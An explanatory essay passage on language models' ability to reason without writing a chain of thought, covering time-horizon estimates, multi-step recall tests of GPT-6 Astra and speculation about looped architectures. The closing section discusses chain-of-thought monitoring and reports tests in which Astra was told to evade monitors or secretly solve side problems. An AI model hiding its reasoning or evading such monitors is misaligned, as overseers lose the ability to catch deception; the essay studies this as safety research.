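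Success with Kevin's language doesn't guarantee success with parity. Many texts name Python's creator, but few state that October is an even month, so a model may have to convert October to ten first. GPT-4 learned both the birthdays and the calendar in pretraining and still failed at parity. We can't infer much about comparison from either result, because in comparison the model can look up both people's months at the same time.

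### Measuring direct answers in minutes

Another way to measure what a model can do without writing is its no-CoT time horizon. Researchers record or estimate how long each task takes a person, test the model with direct answers, and fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, and a is negative because longer tasks are usually harder. The horizon, e^(−b/a), is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

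Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems and estimated that the horizon of Anthropic's leading models was doubling every nine months. *Think Fast*, by Gould and colleagues (2026), used a much wider set of tasks, most of which require a single-token answer, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a horizon of about 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from 50 seconds to about an hour. The paper's median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

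GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, already seems to have a horizon well past that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Redwood's rate of doubling, an increase of that size would take about 28 months. The Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

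*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used the tasks from *Think Fast* and estimated a similar time horizon, probably 15 to 40 minutes. But this estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so its success rate barely fell as the tasks got longer, which left little decline to fit a curve to. Fitting the curve to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit.

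To get a more plausible value, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra scored almost perfectly, the horizon fell to 9 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well succeed at some tasks of two hours or more, and that the data supported only a horizon above 8 minutes.

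The estimate is so unstable because the fitted curve is almost flat. In the fit without imaginary benchmarks, a was −0.276. If Astra's success rate on tasks at the horizon rose from 50% to 55%, and the rest of the curve moved with it, the horizon would roughly double. The scores on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret:

| Benchmark, direct answers | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
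| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64 | 89 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra answered all 1,000 lookup questions correctly, including chains of ten lookups. The test's name, "n-hop lookup", suggests that the prompt lists the links. If so, the test measures how well a model follows a chain, not whether it can recall the links from its parameters. The science questions depend more on stored facts. Astra gained 25 points on them, but the gain could also come from greater scientific knowledge.

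In any case, a time horizon is a poor guide to whether a model can answer Anya's question, because the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably show how hard it is for a model. Someone who knows the birthday can recall the month and say whether it is even in a few seconds, so a horizon of several minutes would suggest that a model finds the question trivial. Models do recall the month easily, but GPT-4 could not classify it.

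### Chains of stored facts in GPT-6 Astra

An informal test by Subramani (2026) comes closer, because its questions require a model to recall facts and then use them. He wrote 24 questions and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. He told the models to begin with the final answer and checked that OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens.

One question requires the model to recall the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count its letters, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly all 20 times, and Sol did so 30% of the time.

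Subramani then made the airport harder to identify. The other versions of the question don't mention Belgrade and instead describe it as the national capital farthest downstream on a river:

| How the question identifies the city | Samples per model | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| By its place on the Danube | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| By its place on the longest river through Ulm | 50 | 62 | 4 |
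| By its place on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Each row adds one more fact to recall. The drop from 70% to 62% could easily be chance, but the last drop, to 20%, is too large to be chance. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the length of the chain seems to matter as well as how familiar each fact is. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when at least one fact is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

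Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the geography became more complicated, which suggests that it was not relying only on a shortcut. Few international airports bear an inventor's name, so the words "inventor" and "airport" might suggest the right surname without any geography. Liu and colleagues found signs of this kind of direct association in their work on longer chains. But all four versions contain those words and have the same answer, so Astra's accuracy should not have fallen if it had relied on the association alone or simply favoured that element.

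The question about Belgrade includes a step much like classification. Counting the letters in a recalled surname gives a number that many other surnames share, just as classifying October by parity gives the label "even", which it shares with five other months. Astra could then use this number to find an element. This is the best sign in these tests that a recent model could judge whether a famous person's birth month is odd or even without writing out its reasoning.

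It is still one question about one famous inventor. Repeating it 20 times shows how consistently Astra answers it, but not how well Astra would do on other inventors. Even the consistency is uncertain, because a model that was right only 86% of the time would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time. Subramani chose the questions himself and describes the test as unsystematic. In the biography experiments, by contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li tested parity on tens of thousands of held-out people.

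Another question in the set asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra always answered it correctly, and Sol never did. Neither model could decode a short message from a worked example of its cipher. According to Subramani, a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the non-puzzle questions that Astra often got wrong, which is well below Astra's estimated time horizon.

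An arithmetic test suggests that Astra's improvement isn't only due to better recall. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the model must give one variable's final value after a sequence of random calculations on up to four variables, such as b = b − d. Astra handled sequences about four times as long as Sol did before accuracy fell to 50%.

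The benchmark's creator later found that Astra could predict some of the results without doing every step, and made new versions that block the most obvious shortcuts by using operations such as swapping two variables. All the models scored lower on these, but Astra could still handle sequences about three times as long as the other models. Every number is in the prompt, so this advantage must come from doing more steps without writing them down.

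### Is looping the reason?

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping. Looping has helped smaller models combine stored facts, so it would be an obvious explanation for Astra's results, but this explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out from OpenAI's public statements.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, treats the report as fact. He writes that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka, who specializes in language model architecture, wrote soon after the release that looping was highly likely but OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

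*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes Pachocki's statement that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not mention loops or give a number of layers. The post's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops, but as Raschka points out, the statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers.

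OpenAI's system card confirms that Astra can do far more without chain of thought than earlier models. It also says that architectural changes did not cause a related change, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI says the two changes are correlated, but they may have different causes. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement in direct answers to greater intelligence, not to recurrence or to training against chain of thought. He finds this explanation unconvincing because it doesn't include a mechanism.

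He suspects looping, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts and lets it carry forward more information than a single written token can hold. Raschka thinks better training methods and data are probably the main reasons for Astra's performance, though he is writing about its performance in general. He notes that a larger model with no loops could also do more of its work without writing it down.

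Pachocki's statement about depth doesn't rule out Subramani's explanation, because Kohli's looped models could combine facts that ordinary models of the same depth could not. But Kohli's models were small and had specialized training, so the same effect may not account for an eightfold increase in Astra's maths horizon.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises the possibility that computation in some looped transformers could get deeper with every token, even if the tokens were only filler. A transformer caches vectors from earlier tokens so that attention can use them later. To save memory, some looped designs let later loops overwrite the vectors cached by earlier ones. The first loop at a new token could then read what a late loop had computed at the previous token.

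For Anya's question, this would have much the same effect as writing "October", but the model wouldn't have to write the word. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way, and one reader replied that it would contradict other statements from OpenAI. Still, the idea shows that limiting the number of loops per token doesn't necessarily limit how much a model can work out before it answers.

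### Monitoring written reasoning

Direct-answer ability matters for safety because developers read models' chains of thought, usually with the help of other models, to catch plans to deceive people or break rules. This works best when a model can't carry out such a plan without writing it down. A model that can silently recall several facts and act on them has less need to write, so its text may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, based mostly on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. But when OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems while working on software, a monitor that could see everything it wrote and did always caught it. OpenAI used only problems that Astra needed written reasoning to solve. Monitoring is therefore most useful for tasks that are too long for a model to do silently,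 and it covers fewer tasks as models get better at answering directly.
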